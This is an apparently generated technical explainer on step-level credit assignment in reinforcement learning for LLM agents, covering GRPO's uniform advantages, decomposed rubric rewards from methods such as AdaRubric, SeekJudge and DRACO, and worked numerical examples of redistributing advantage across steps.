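# Step-level credit assignment from decomposed outcome feedback in LLM agents

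## Why one final grade teaches an agent little about its steps

Step-level credit assignment from decomposed outcome feedback is a way to train agents built on large language models (LLMs). It splits the grade for a finished task into separately scored parts, identifies which of the agent's steps each part depends on, and makes those steps more or less likely depending on that part's score. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives rewards, and shifts towards the behaviour that earned more.

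An LLM agent takes actions as well as writing text. It might query a search engine, read the results, fill in a form and report back. A trajectory, or rollout, is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final answer or state. It consists of steps, each made up of one model output with its action, such as a tool call, and the result that comes back (some papers call this a turn). In the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) puts agent trajectories at 10 to more than 100 steps. They often contain 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

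Training an agent usually relies on a single outcome reward given at the end, such as whether a program passes its tests. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each step contributed to that outcome, and it gets harder as trajectories get longer. In Zhang's example, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions that follow it. The outcome reward can also mislead when the agent succeeds. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) points out that successful trajectories contain redundant or lucky steps, while failed ones contain mostly correct steps.

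### How a reward changes the model

An LLM produces text by giving every possible next token a probability and drawing one. For each token it produced, changing the model's parameters in a certain direction would make that token more likely in that context. A policy-gradient method multiplies this direction by a signed number, called the advantage, and adds up the results over all tokens. The sign of the advantage determines whether the method pushes the token's probability up or down, and its size determines how strongly.

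So a great deal depends on where the advantage comes from. The usual choice in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect from any point in a trajectory. GRPO does without a critic. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same task and compares their rewards with one another:

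$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

$R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The contribution of rollout $i$ to the update is then

$$A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x,\, y_{i,<t})$$

where $x$ is the task, $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of the rollout and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. (The complete method also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy. Neither changes the point that follows.)

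In GRPO, the advantage can differ between rollouts but is the same for every token within one. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that this follows from the set-up. The only reward comes at the end and is not discounted, so the reward still to come is the same at every token, and GRPO subtracts the same group mean from it each time. Under this outcome-only training, all steps of an agent's trajectory receive the same scalar, however much they differ (*ProAS*, 2026).

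### A flight, a booking and an email

Suppose an agent has to arrange a trip. It searches for a flight (step 1), books it (step 2) and emails the confirmation (step 3), writing 100 tokens at each step. A good result meets three criteria: the right flight, a price within budget and a correct email. For simplicity, assume the first criterion depends mainly on the search, the second on the booking and the third on the email. Four rollouts, A to D, form a group.

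| Rollout | Right flight | Within budget | Correct email | Reward: fraction passed | Advantage | Reward: all or nothing | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | 2/3 | +0.45 | 0 | −0.58 |
| B | yes | yes | yes | 1 | +1.34 | 1 | +1.73 |
| C | yes | no | no | 1/3 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | no | no | no | 0 | −1.34 | 0 | −0.58 |

If the reward is the fraction of criteria passed, the mean is 1/2 and the standard deviation is 0.373, so A's advantage is (2/3 − 1/2) / 0.373, or about +0.45. All 300 of A's tokens get this same advantage, including the 100 in the wrong email, so the update pushes the model towards that email as hard as towards the correct search.

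An all-or-nothing reward makes the opposite error. Only B gets a reward, so the mean is 1/4 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Every token of A gets about −0.58, so the update discourages a correct search and an affordable booking because of a later email. A's tokens get the same value as those of D, which got nothing right.

These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of rollouts, as *Selective Rollout* (Zhai and Wang, 2026) does. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of rollouts. Using the sample version would shrink A's two advantages to +0.39 and −0.50 without changing their signs.

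The errors in outcome-only training do partly cancel. Correct searches occur in A, B and C, and under the all-or-nothing reward their average advantage is +0.19, against −0.58 for D's wrong search. If the three good searches look alike, the group as a whole still moves the model towards searching well. Mishra and colleagues describe the return from a single rollout in standard terms, as an unbiased but high-variance estimate of what an action is worth. There isn't much noise to average away with three steps, but with sixty, the effect of each step has to be separated from the variation in the other fifty-nine. The obvious solution is to use more rollouts, but that would add a lot of running time, and generating rollouts already took about 95% of the running time in Zhai and Wang's training.

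### When the whole group scores the same

A group produces no gradient when all its rollouts earn the same reward. Each reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, which leaves the fraction undefined. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard implementations then set all the advantages to zero.

All the rollouts in a group often get the same grade. If the model solves a task with probability $p$ and the reward is pass or fail, this happens in a group of $G$ rollouts with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For eight rollouts, that is under 1% at $p = 0.5$ but 43% at $p = 0.1$ or $p = 0.9$. Zhai and Wang ran a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 household tasks in the text environment ALFWorld, with eight rollouts per task. Every rollout failed in 25 groups, and every rollout succeeded in 14. In mathematics, Koyluoglu gave an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter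 model eight attempts at each of 37,970 problems and found that it failed every attempt or solved every attempt on 51.4% of them.

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28–45% of training batches in its mathematics runs lost their signal this way. Across 245 runs, the rate of collapse early in training accounted for about 62% of the variance in final accuracy. But those runs differed in model size and problem difficulty, which probably affect both quantities, so the correlation is modest evidence that the missing gradients lowered final accuracy.

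Uniform groups also weaken the training signal from the other groups in the batch. The update averages over all the rollouts in a batch, and a rollout with zero advantage adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the denominator. If half of a batch has zero advantage, the gradient is half as large as it would be without those rollouts. When Zhai and Wang stopped groups early that were likely to be uniform and dropped them, the share of zero-advantage rollouts fell from about 40% to about 28%, and the gradient grew by a factor of 1.16, close to what this arithmetic predicts.

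Groups that almost agree have a different quirk. Their standard deviation is small, so dividing by it makes individual advantages large, a side effect that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. With four successes in eight, each success gets +1.00. A lone success in eight gets +2.65, on every token, and a lone success is where one would most expect to find lucky steps. (The lopsided group still has less total influence: Koyluoglu proves that the summed size of the advantages in a group is proportional to the spread of its pass-or-fail rewards.)

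Most remedies work around uniform groups. *DAPO* (2025) generates more groups than it needs and discards the uniform ones. Koyluoglu predicts which problems will give mixed results before generating anything, and reached the same accuracy as *DAPO* with about half the rollouts. He and colleagues include artificial reward values when computing the mean and standard deviation, which restores a gradient. However, the real rollouts in the group still have equal rewards, so they get equal advantages and the update pushes them all up or all down.

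None of this recovers what the rollouts did differently. *TRCA* (2026) notes that failed rollouts with equal outcomes may have behaved differently along the way, but the outcomes can't rank them. Using the fraction of criteria passed as the reward doesn't always solve this. If four flight rollouts each satisfy two of the three criteria, but not all the same two, every reward is 2/3 and every advantage is zero. The component scores, which grade each part of the outcome separately, hold good evidence about searching, booking and emailing, but that evidence is lost when they are added up.

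### Dividing a reward over time or over its parts

Reinforcement-learning researchers were splitting rewards in two ways long before LLM agents existed. They divided a return (the total reward of a trajectory) over time, so that each step got a share, or over components, so that each thing the reward measured was counted separately.

The best-known work on the first is *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018, revised 2019), which trains a network to predict the final return from the sequence of states and actions so far. In the preferred variant, each step's reward is the change it causes in the prediction. In rollout A, the prediction might be 0.50 before the search, rise to 0.70 after it and to 0.85 after the booking, then drop to 0.67 after the wrong email. The steps would earn +0.20, +0.15 and −0.18. These rewards replace the delayed reward, whereas potential-based shaping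 keeps it and adds intermediate rewards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing a return in this way leaves the best policies unchanged even when the redistribution is imperfect, although a poor one makes learning slower.

Later methods find each step's share of the return in different ways. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one method that fits a reward for every step so that the rewards sum to the return, and another that spreads the return evenly across the steps. GRPO does something similar to the even spread with its advantages.

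Dividing reward among components is an older idea. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent from subagents, each with its own reward function. Each subagent learns Q-values, which are predictions of the future reward from each available action, and a central arbitrator picks the action with the highest total Q-value. The combined behaviour is optimal if each subagent learns from the actions the whole agent takes, using the algorithm Sarsa. It is not optimal with ordinary Q-learning, because each subagent's predictions assume that the agent will next take the action that subagent rates highest.

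van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, gave up the guarantee of optimality on purpose, in exchange for components that are easier to learn. In one test an agent collects fruit on a small grid with ten possible fruit locations. They gave each location its own reward and its own output on a shared network, and the agent did clearly better than one that learned the total reward with an identical network.

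The two divisions met in language models with Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They trained separate reward models for irrelevant or repetitive text, for factual errors and for missing information. The first scores each sub-sentence, the second each sentence and the third the whole answer. Leaving out a penalty for drifting from the original model, the reward at token $t$ is

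$$r_t = \sum_{k} \sum_{j} \mathbf{1}[t = T_j^k]\; w_k\, R_k(x, y, j)$$

The sums run over kinds of error $k$ and segments $j$ of the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score for error $k$ on segment $j$, $w_k$ is its weight, and the bracket applies the score only at the segment's last token, $T_j^k$. On long-form question answering, this training beat training on overall preferences in every error category. In a simpler experiment that changed only the timing, scoring toxicity after every sentence instead of once at the end lowered the average worst-case toxicity from 0.130 to 0.081. Both tasks were single answers, though, where a factual error is in the sentence that states it. An agent's budget overrun may show up in the final state many steps after the choice that caused it.

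Methods that train agents on decomposed outcome feedback divide credit both by skill and by place in the trajectory. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) motivates this with two rollouts of a simulated science experiment that both end with a reward of 0.4. In one, the agent fails to gather the items it needs. In the other, it gathers them but misreads the results. GRPO assigns both rollouts the same advantage. If that advantage is negative, training discourages the gathering in the second rollout, even though the agent did it well. Fixing this requires a score for each skill and some indication of where in the trajectory the agent used it.

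### Outcome supervision, process supervision and the two granularities

Another response to the single final grade is process supervision, which rewards each step, whereas outcome supervision rewards only the finished result. *DeepSeekMath* already used GRPO with both. In the process version, a process reward model (a network trained to score individual reasoning steps) grades each step, and GRPO normalises the scores over the whole group. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards.

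Suppose such a model gives each step in the flight group a 1 if it did its part and a 0 if it didn't. Six of the twelve marks are 1, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the normalised marks are +1 and −1. Each step's credit is the sum of its own normalised mark and those of the steps after it, so in rollout A the email gets −1, the booking 0 and the search +1. These values describe A far better than giving every step +0.45. C's correct search still gets −1 because two failures come after it.

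In *DeepSeekMath*, process supervision did better than outcome supervision on two mathematics benchmarks with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. However, process reward models need human annotation or a trained verifier, as Terzolo and colleagues note. They also give each step a single score, so if an agent reasons from a wrong premise and passes a wrong argument to a tool in the same step, the score doesn't separate the two failures. Decomposed outcome feedback instead splits the result into criteria first, then connects those criteria to steps.

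Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) name the two choices involved in *CM2*. Criteria granularity is how finely the evaluation is divided, from a single verdict on the task to a long checklist. Assignment granularity is how finely the training signal is divided, from one signal for the whole trajectory to one for each step or token. The two are independent. The all-or-nothing reward is coarse in both. Rewarding the fraction of criteria passed makes the criteria finer but leaves the assignment coarse, which is why A's wrong email earned +0.45. A process reward model that gives one mark per step has finer assignment but coarse criteria.

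Zhang et al. settled on many criteria but coarse credit assignment, because noise in their simulated tools and in the scoring made finer assignment less stable. Gandhi et al. and Terzolo et al. assign credit to individual steps or tokens, so they also need a way to trace each criterion to the steps responsible for it.

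## How a final grade is split into component scores

For the flight task, a script could supply the component scores by looking up the booking, comparing its price with the budget and searching the sent email for the confirmation number. AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents work with nine simulated apps, grades its tasks with programmatic tests. Gandhi and colleagues point out that such tests are hard to game, but that many kinds of agent work, such as customer support and open-ended research, don't have them.

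Programmatic checks also make mistakes. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, give three reasons for this with agents that operate a computer through its screen. A rule can't list every acceptable answer, its code breaks when an app updates, and its stored answer goes out of date, for example when a company appoints a new chief executive. They compared rule-based grades with a language model's verdicts on about 1,000 trajectories. The two disagreed on 71. A person reviewed those without knowing which verdict came from the model, and agreed with the model on 48.

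When no program can check the result, a language model, called the judge, usually scores the trajectory against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Terzolo and colleagues use a rubric that stays fixed throughout training. It lists named competencies with set weights for each kind of task, and the model grades itself on each competency from 1 to 5. For research reports, their overall reward combines a judge's rubric scores with formatting scores that a program computes. A fixed list gives every rollout the same components, but its items have to be general enough to suit all of them. Other methods use a separate rubric for each task, or add criteria based on what the agent did.

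### Adding up the scores

The standard way to turn criterion scores into a reward is a weighted sum. In the survey by Shan and Shao (2026), *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, it has this form:

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{j} w_j\, s_j(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y$ is the answer or trajectory, $s_j$ is its score on criterion $j$, and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight. With equal weights, the grade is the fraction of criteria passed. If the weights were 0.5 for the right flight, 0.3 for the budget and 0.2 for the email, rollout A would earn 0.8 and rollout C 0.5.

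*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a normalised score with non-negative weights and lets the judge give a probability that a criterion is met instead of a yes or no. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) allows both positive and negative weights, so a criterion can describe a fault and subtract from the total.

The weights reflect how much each criterion should matter, not how well it separates the current rollouts. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) replaces the sum with the kind of statistical model that examiners use for test questions. The model estimates a hidden quality from the whole pattern of verdicts and gives more influence to criteria that tell better rollouts from worse ones. On hard and very hard criteria in medicine and science, this method scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than GRPO.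 It still produces one number per rollout, so it can rank rollouts better but doesn't show which part of a rollout went wrong.

### Pass or fail, or a scale

Judges agree with human annotators more often when they grade only pass or fail. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark with 2,593 criteria for research reports, agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 with two grades and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. These figures are macro F1, which averages performance over the possible grades and is 1 for perfect agreement. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell reports apart. But some of the drop is expected, because three grades offer more ways to disagree and macro F1 counts confusing "partly met" with "fully met" as a complete miss.

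Pass-or-fail verdicts also lose information. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) treats each verdict as a hidden score compared with a cutoff. If the cutoff is 3, hidden scores of 2 and 4 produce the same verdicts as scores of 1 and 5, so the reward can't show whether answers moved closer to the cutoff or further from it. Cole constructed 14 such stretches of the scale for a judge of mathematics and science answers, and all 14 could be detected with three grades but none with pass-or-fail verdicts. Cole therefore recommends at least three grades, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, although the statistical model behind the analysis did not fit a third dataset, of health answers.

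Longer scales can also match human ratings less well. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had the same judges score the same items on different scales, and a scale of 0 to 5 matched human ratings best. The judges' scores were consistent across scales on fairly objective tasks but much less so on open-ended ones, where the choice of scale seems to change how a judge applies the rubric.

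How much information a coarse verdict loses probably depends on how many criteria there are and how broad they are. Twenty narrow pass-or-fail criteria can still produce 21 different totals, but five broad ones can produce only six, so a rubric with a few broad dimensions has more need of a scale. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* collects three-way verdicts and converts them to two-way ones for training, to remove the noise in the middle category.

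### A grade for every step and dimension

*AdaRubric* (Ding, 2026) scores each trajectory on a few broad dimensions, five by default. A language model reads the task description and writes a rubric that gives each dimension a weight and describes what earns each grade, from 1 (broken) through 3 (acceptable) to 5 (exemplary). For fixing a bug in a software project, the dimensions were understanding the issue, navigating the code, correctness, test coverage and keeping the change small. AdaRubric generates one rubric per task type and reuses it for every trajectory of that type.

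The judge then evaluates each step once per dimension, returning a score $s_{k,j}$ from 1 to 5 for step $k$ on dimension $j$ and a confidence $c_{k,j}$ from 0 to 1. The confidence is low when the step has little to do with the dimension, so it works as a measure of relevance. A web task of about eight steps takes 40 calls to the judge.

AdaRubric has three ways to combine a dimension's step scores. The default is a weighted mean:

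$$\bar{s}_j = \frac{\sum_k u_k\, c_{k,j}\, s_{k,j}}{\sum_k u_k\, c_{k,j}}, \qquad u_k = e^{\lambda k/(K-1)}$$

$K$ is the number of steps, and $u_k$ gives later steps more weight. At the default $\lambda = 0.5$, the last step counts about 1.65 times as much as the first. The second option is the geometric mean, which is more sensitive to low scores than an ordinary average. The third is the minimum, intended for safety-critical tasks in which one bad step should disqualify the attempt.

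Suppose the judge grades rollout A on its email. It gives the search and the booking a neutral 3 with confidence 0.1, and the wrong email a 1 with confidence 0.9. Leaving $u_k$ aside, the weighted mean is 1.5/1.1, or about 1.4, close to the grade of the one step that matters. The geometric mean is 2.1 and the minimum is 1. Both ignore the confidences, so irrelevant steps count in full. (Ding's main text leaves the confidences out of the denominator, which here would give 0.5, below the lowest possible grade. The appendix includes them.)

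The total score of a trajectory is the weighted sum of its dimension scores. Ding uses the totals mainly for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Two trajectories form a pair if their totals differ by at least 0.5. DPO compares whole trajectories without the step scores, so it penalizes a good search in the worse trajectory along with everything else in it.

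### How an average hides a failed dimension

A weighted sum lets high scores on some dimensions offset a failure on another. In Ding's example, an agent scores 5 for searching, 5 for extracting information and 1 for reasoning. The total is 3.8, which implies a weight of 0.3 on reasoning (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8). A filter that keeps trajectories scoring at least 3.5 would keep this one despite its failed reasoning. More dimensions make the problem worse. With five equally weighted dimensions, four 5s and a 1 average 4.2.

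AdaRubric addresses this with a filter that sets a separate minimum for each dimension. With a minimum of 3 for reasoning, the example fails whatever its total. Ding also states that no single threshold on the total could have the same effect, but the proof relies on the other scores being able to rise without limit. On a scale that stops at 5, a threshold of 4.4 would exclude every trajectory with a reasoning score below 3. However, it would also exclude a trajectory that scored 4 on everything, so there is still a practical reason to use separate minimums.

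The filter removes masked failures from the training data, so the model learns nothing from them. Ding's algorithm requires both members of a pair to pass the filter, so the trajectory with the broken reasoning isn't used as a bad example of reasoning or a good example of searching.

### AdaRubric's agreement with people and its training gains

Ding compared the scores with the judgements of three human annotators on 300 pairs of trajectories from each of three benchmarks. With the filter on, the correlation was 0.79 on WebArena (tasks on websites), 0.74 on ToolBench (chains of calls to online services) and 0.77 on AgentBench (code, operating systems and databases). GPT-4 without a rubric reached 0.64, 0.60 and 0.62.

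The gap overstates what task-specific rubrics contribute. A judge that made as many calls as AdaRubric, but used a fixed rubric of helpfulness, fluency and safety, reached 0.68 on WebArena. The filter kept only 61.5% of the WebArena pairs, which may have left an easier set. Ding reports 0.71 to 0.75 for unfiltered versions, so by those figures tailoring the rubric to the task adds 0.03 to 0.07.

The training gains were larger. A 7-billion-parameter model completed 12.3% of WebArena tasks before training and 27.8% after DPO on AdaRubric's pairs. Training on pairs from Prometheus, a language model specialised in grading, raised the rate to 21.0%. AdaRubric's pairs also outperformed Prometheus's by 8.5 points on ToolBench and 7.7 points on AgentBench. When AdaRubric's scores were used as the reward for PPO, WebArena success reached 30.2%, compared with 23.6% for Prometheus.

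An ablation, which removes or replaces parts of a method to see what they contribute, gave these results on WebArena:

| Version | Correlation with human judgements | Task success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Generic fixed dimensions | 0.51 | 19.1% |
| Fixed dimensions written by hand for the domain | 0.65 | 22.4% |
| Generated dimensions, no confidence weighting | 0.72 | 24.0% |
| Generated dimensions, no filter | 0.75 | 25.2% |
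| Complete method | 0.79 | 27.8% |

The largest step in correlation, 0.14, comes from replacing generic dimensions with ones that a person wrote for the domain. Generating them automatically adds another 0.07. So most of the benefit of relevant criteria is available without a new rubric for every type of task, at least on one benchmark. (The generic rubric's 0.51 is hard to square with the 0.68 of the fixed-rubric judge above, so the exact sizes deserve some caution.)

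Ding inspected 50 cases in which AdaRubric and the annotators disagreed. The most common cause, accounting for 32% of the cases, was that AdaRubric gave too much credit for partly completing tasks that only count when finished.

### Criteria drawn from the agent's own attempts

AdaRubric's criteria come from the task description, so they can only cover failures that a model foresees. Gandhi and colleagues add criteria after the agent has acted. Their method, DRACO, takes a group of six rollouts of the same task, and a judge (GPT-5.4 in most runs) builds one rubric for all six:

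1. The judge reads the agent's instructions and proposes up to 15 criteria.
2. It reads each rollout and proposes up to 10 more, aimed at what that rollout got wrong or left out.
3. It merges the proposals into at most 24 criteria. If one mistake would fail two criteria, it combines them, because the reward would otherwise count that mistake twice.
4. It marks every rollout as pass, fail or not applicable on each criterion. A criterion about recovering from errors doesn't apply to a rollout that had none, so the agent can't earn a pass without being tested.
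5. The training code drops every criterion that no rollout in the group failed.

For a task that asked the agent to accept payment requests from friends and coworkers, the criteria included whether the agent used the contact list to decide who qualified and whether it approved all the eligible requests and no others. The judge also identifies the steps behind each verdict, and DRACO later uses this information to move credit between steps.

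With $p_i$ passes and $f_i$ fails among the criteria that apply to rollout $i$, the reward is

$$R_i = \frac{p_i - f_i}{p_i + f_i}$$

or 0 if none apply. Two passes and three fails give −0.2. That can still earn a positive advantage, and in one logged case it did, because the rest of the group scored lower on average.

This reward equals twice the fraction of criteria passed, minus one, and GRPO's normalisation cancels both the doubling and the subtraction. In the flight group, the rewards become 1/3, 1, −1/3 and −1, but the advantages are the same as those computed from the fractions. Dropping criteria that every rollout passed doesn't change these advantages either, as long as every criterion applies to every rollout, because it shifts and scales all the rewards alike. The rewards stay informative through the supply of new criteria that some rollouts pass and others fail.

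### Why fixed rubrics stop discriminating

To measure the value of that supply, Gandhi and colleagues also built a fixed rubric. They collected 720 rollouts from the untrained model, eight for each of 90 AppWorld training tasks, and had GPT-5.4 propose criteria and narrow them to 21. Of those rollouts, 81.8% failed the hardest criterion, which was not to print passwords or other secrets, and 2.8% failed the easiest, which was to use only permitted tools.

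With the fixed rubric, the pass rate reached the mid-90s within about 25 of the 100 training steps and stayed there. From then on, most rollouts passed nearly everything, so their rewards differed little. Over the whole of training, the pass rate averaged 94.8% and 95.8% in the two runs with the fixed rubric, compared with 66.9% and 74.2% in the two runs with changing rubrics.

When Gandhi and colleagues scored DRACO's rollouts against the fixed rubric, which had not been used in DRACO's training, the rollouts passed 91.3% of it, so the lower pass rates don't mean worse behaviour. The few criteria that recurred across tasks, such as protecting secrets and fetching every page of a long list, were already in the fixed rubric. But 84.4% of the distinct criteria each appeared in only one task, and a list shared by 90 tasks can't cover those.

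The lower pass rate is partly inevitable, because the prompts ask for criteria that rollouts fail and the last stage discards any that no rollout failed. This shows that the rubrics still separate rollouts, but not whether they do so by the right criteria. Gandhi and colleagues had no human raters check the criteria, and they didn't measure how much noise comes from scoring the same task against different criteria at different times.

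The quality of changing rubrics depends heavily on the model that writes them. Gandhi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4's work to the 27-billion-parameter model they were training. It applied existing criteria well, matching 89.4% of GPT-5.4's verdicts, where a judge that passed everything would have matched 72.0%. It was much worse at writing criteria. It reproduced only about a fifth of GPT-5.4's, while GPT-5.4 reproduced 43% of its own when it worked from a different rollout of the same task. In the merging stage, the 27B model kept 15.3 criteria per group, compared with GPT-5.4's 6.3. Only 31.3% of the criteria it kept were failed by at least one rollout, compared with 46.5% of those GPT-5.4 kept.

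### Step scores averaged back into one number

A method can score components and steps in detail and still give every step the same credit. SeekJudge, which Wan and colleagues built to judge agents that operate a computer, scores each trajectory from 0 to 100 on seven dimensions, including how much of the goal the agent completed, how much of its path was redundant and how reliable the evidence of success is. It also puts every step into one of nine classes with fixed scores, such as +0.15 for completing a sub-goal, 0 for a neutral step, −0.05 for a pointless repetition and −0.15 for a harmful wrong action.

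For training, Wan and colleagues drop the two dimensions that describe only the goal, because they should be the same for every rollout of a task and can't separate them. A small statistical model turns the other five into a trajectory score $S_i$. They fitted it to about 1,000 rollouts with rule-based grades, so it learned how much each dimension should count from past outcomes. The reward for a rollout of $N_i$ steps with step scores $S_{i,k}$ is then

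$$R_i = S_i + \frac{2}{N_i} \sum_{k=1}^{N_i} S_{i,k}$$

GRPO turns $R_i$ into one advantage and applies it to every step. Suppose that in a ten-step rollout, one step completes a sub-goal, one is harmful and eight are neutral. The step scores sum to zero, so the reward is the same as if all ten steps had been neutral. Although the judge scored the good and bad steps differently, training reinforces or discourages both with equal weight.

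The step scores can still help by ranking whole rollouts better. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on presentation software succeeded on 30.4% of test tasks with the rule-based reward, 35.9% with SeekJudge's pass-or-fail verdict, 33.6% with the graded trajectory score alone, and 38.8% with the average step score added to the graded score. Repeated runs varied by about 2 points, so the drop from pass-or-fail to graded scores may be chance. The 5.2-point gain from adding the step score is better evidence, but it comes from a single model and application.

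Wan and colleagues also tried keeping the scores separate by adding each step's own score to the trajectory reward before computing that step's advantage. Across two models and three domains, the change in test success ranged from −10.0 to +10.3 points. Both extremes came from the operating-system domain, which had only 12 test tasks. On average, one model got 3.4 points worse and the other hardly changed, so they kept the averaged version as their default.

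## Moving credit to the steps that a verdict cites

In DRACO, Gandhi and colleagues compute one reward and one advantage for each rollout, as GRPO does. They then divide the advantage unevenly among the steps, based on which verdicts each step was responsible for.

After scoring the rollout, the judge identifies these steps in a separate call. It receives the rollout as a numbered list of steps, along with the criteria, the verdicts and the evidence for them. For each criterion, it lists the responsible steps, which the prompt defines as those whose removal or change would have altered the verdict. The judge decides this by reading the rollout, without rerunning it with the step removed or changed. It must cite at least one step for every pass or fail, so that each verdict affects some step's credit. No step contains an omitted action, so for omissions the prompt asks for the step at which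 the agent should have acted, or the last step by which it should have.

### From citations to step advantages

Of the criteria for which the judge cited step $j$, suppose $p_j$ passed and $f_j$ failed. The quality of the step is the fraction that passed:

$$Q_j = \frac{p_j}{p_j + f_j}$$

The weight of the step depends on the sign of the rollout's advantage $A_i$:

$$w_j = \begin{cases} Q_j & \text{if } A_i \ge 0 \\ 1 - Q_j & \text{if } A_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

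In a rollout that GRPO would reinforce, good steps therefore get most of the reinforcement. In one that it would discourage, bad steps get most of the discouragement. Every token in step $j$ then receives the advantage

$$a_j = \frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k} \cdot \frac{A_i N}{n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of tokens in the step and $N$ is the number in all the steps together. Under GRPO, the advantages of a rollout's tokens add up to $A_i N$, which can be called its total push. The fraction $w_j / \sum_k w_k$ is the step's share of that total, and dividing by $n_j$ spreads the share over the step's tokens.

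In the flight group, rollout A found the right flight within budget but sent a wrong email. If the judge cites the search, the booking and the email for their respective criteria, the qualities are 1, 1 and 0. A's advantage is +0.45, so the weights are also 1, 1 and 0, and they sum to 2. With 100 tokens in each step, the search and the booking each get 0.45 × 300 / (100 × 2), or +0.67, and the email gets 0. The same calculation for the whole group gives:

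| Rollout | GRPO, every step | DRACO, search | DRACO, booking | DRACO, email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.45 | +0.67 | +0.67 | 0 |
| B | +1.34 | +1.34 | +1.34 | +1.34 |
| C | −0.45 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| D | −1.34 | −1.34 | −1.34 | −1.34 |

A's wrong email and C's correct search now both get zero advantage, whereas GRPO would reinforce the email and penalize the search. Across the group, the training signal for both steps is still stronger than under GRPO. The average advantage of the three correct searches rises from +0.45 to +0.67, and that of the three wrong emails falls from −0.45 to −0.67.

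### Total push, sign and length

Summing over the steps gives the same total as GRPO applies to those tokens:

$$\sum_j n_j a_j = A_i N$$

The rule redistributes advantage among the steps but keeps the total the same. The gradient still changes, because different tokens change the model's parameters in different directions. Because the total is fixed, the advantages of A's search and booking steps rise from +0.45 to +0.67 when the email fails, even though the judge's assessment of them has not improved.

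None of the weights is negative, so a step's advantage either has the same sign as $A_i$ or is zero. Gandhi and colleagues value this because it limits the damage from a wrong citation, which can send credit to the wrong step but can't turn reinforcement into discouragement. A wrong verdict still can, because the sign of $A_i$ comes from the rollout's reward, which comes from the same judge.

Dividing by $n_j$ keeps long steps from gaining influence through length. Suppose A's booking takes 200 tokens instead of 100. GRPO gives each token +0.45, so the booking's total advantage is 89, twice the search's 45. DRACO gives both steps a total of 89, with +0.89 per token for the search and +0.45 for the booking. Without the division, both steps would get the same advantage per token, and the booking would again have twice the influence.

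Strictly speaking, only a step's share is independent of its length, though Gandhi and colleagues describe its total that way. $N$ includes the step's own tokens, so the 100 extra tokens raise the booking's total from 67 to 89. They raise the search's total by the same amount, so the booking gains nothing relative to the search.

Tokens in short steps can get very large advantages. If a rollout has two steps of equal weight, one of 20 tokens and one of 280, each token gets 7.5 times $A_i$ in the short step and 0.54 times $A_i$ in the long one. GRPO's limit on update size wouldn't curb this, because Gandhi and colleagues train on each batch only once, which leaves the limit inactive in practice.

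The result also depends on how the trajectory is divided into steps. If one step is split into two and each keeps the original weight, the two together receive a larger share of the credit. Gandhi and colleagues treat the boundaries as fixed because each step is one block of code that the agent submits, but the agent still decides how much to put in each block.

### A logged rollout with seven steps

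Gandhi and colleagues illustrate the rule with a real rollout from the eleventh training step, the one that earned a positive advantage with two passes and three fails. The judge cited the first six steps for one pass, which was on a broad criterion, and only step 5 for the other. For the three fails, it cited steps 4 and 6, steps 5 and 6, and steps 3, 4 and 5.

| Step | Passes | Fails | Quality | Share of total push |
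|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 23% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 8% |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 8% |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.61 (inherited) | 14% |

Steps 1 and 2 get three times as much total reinforcement as steps 4 and 6. Because the rollout scored above its group's average, training still reinforces steps 4 and 6, even though two of the three verdicts on each were fails.

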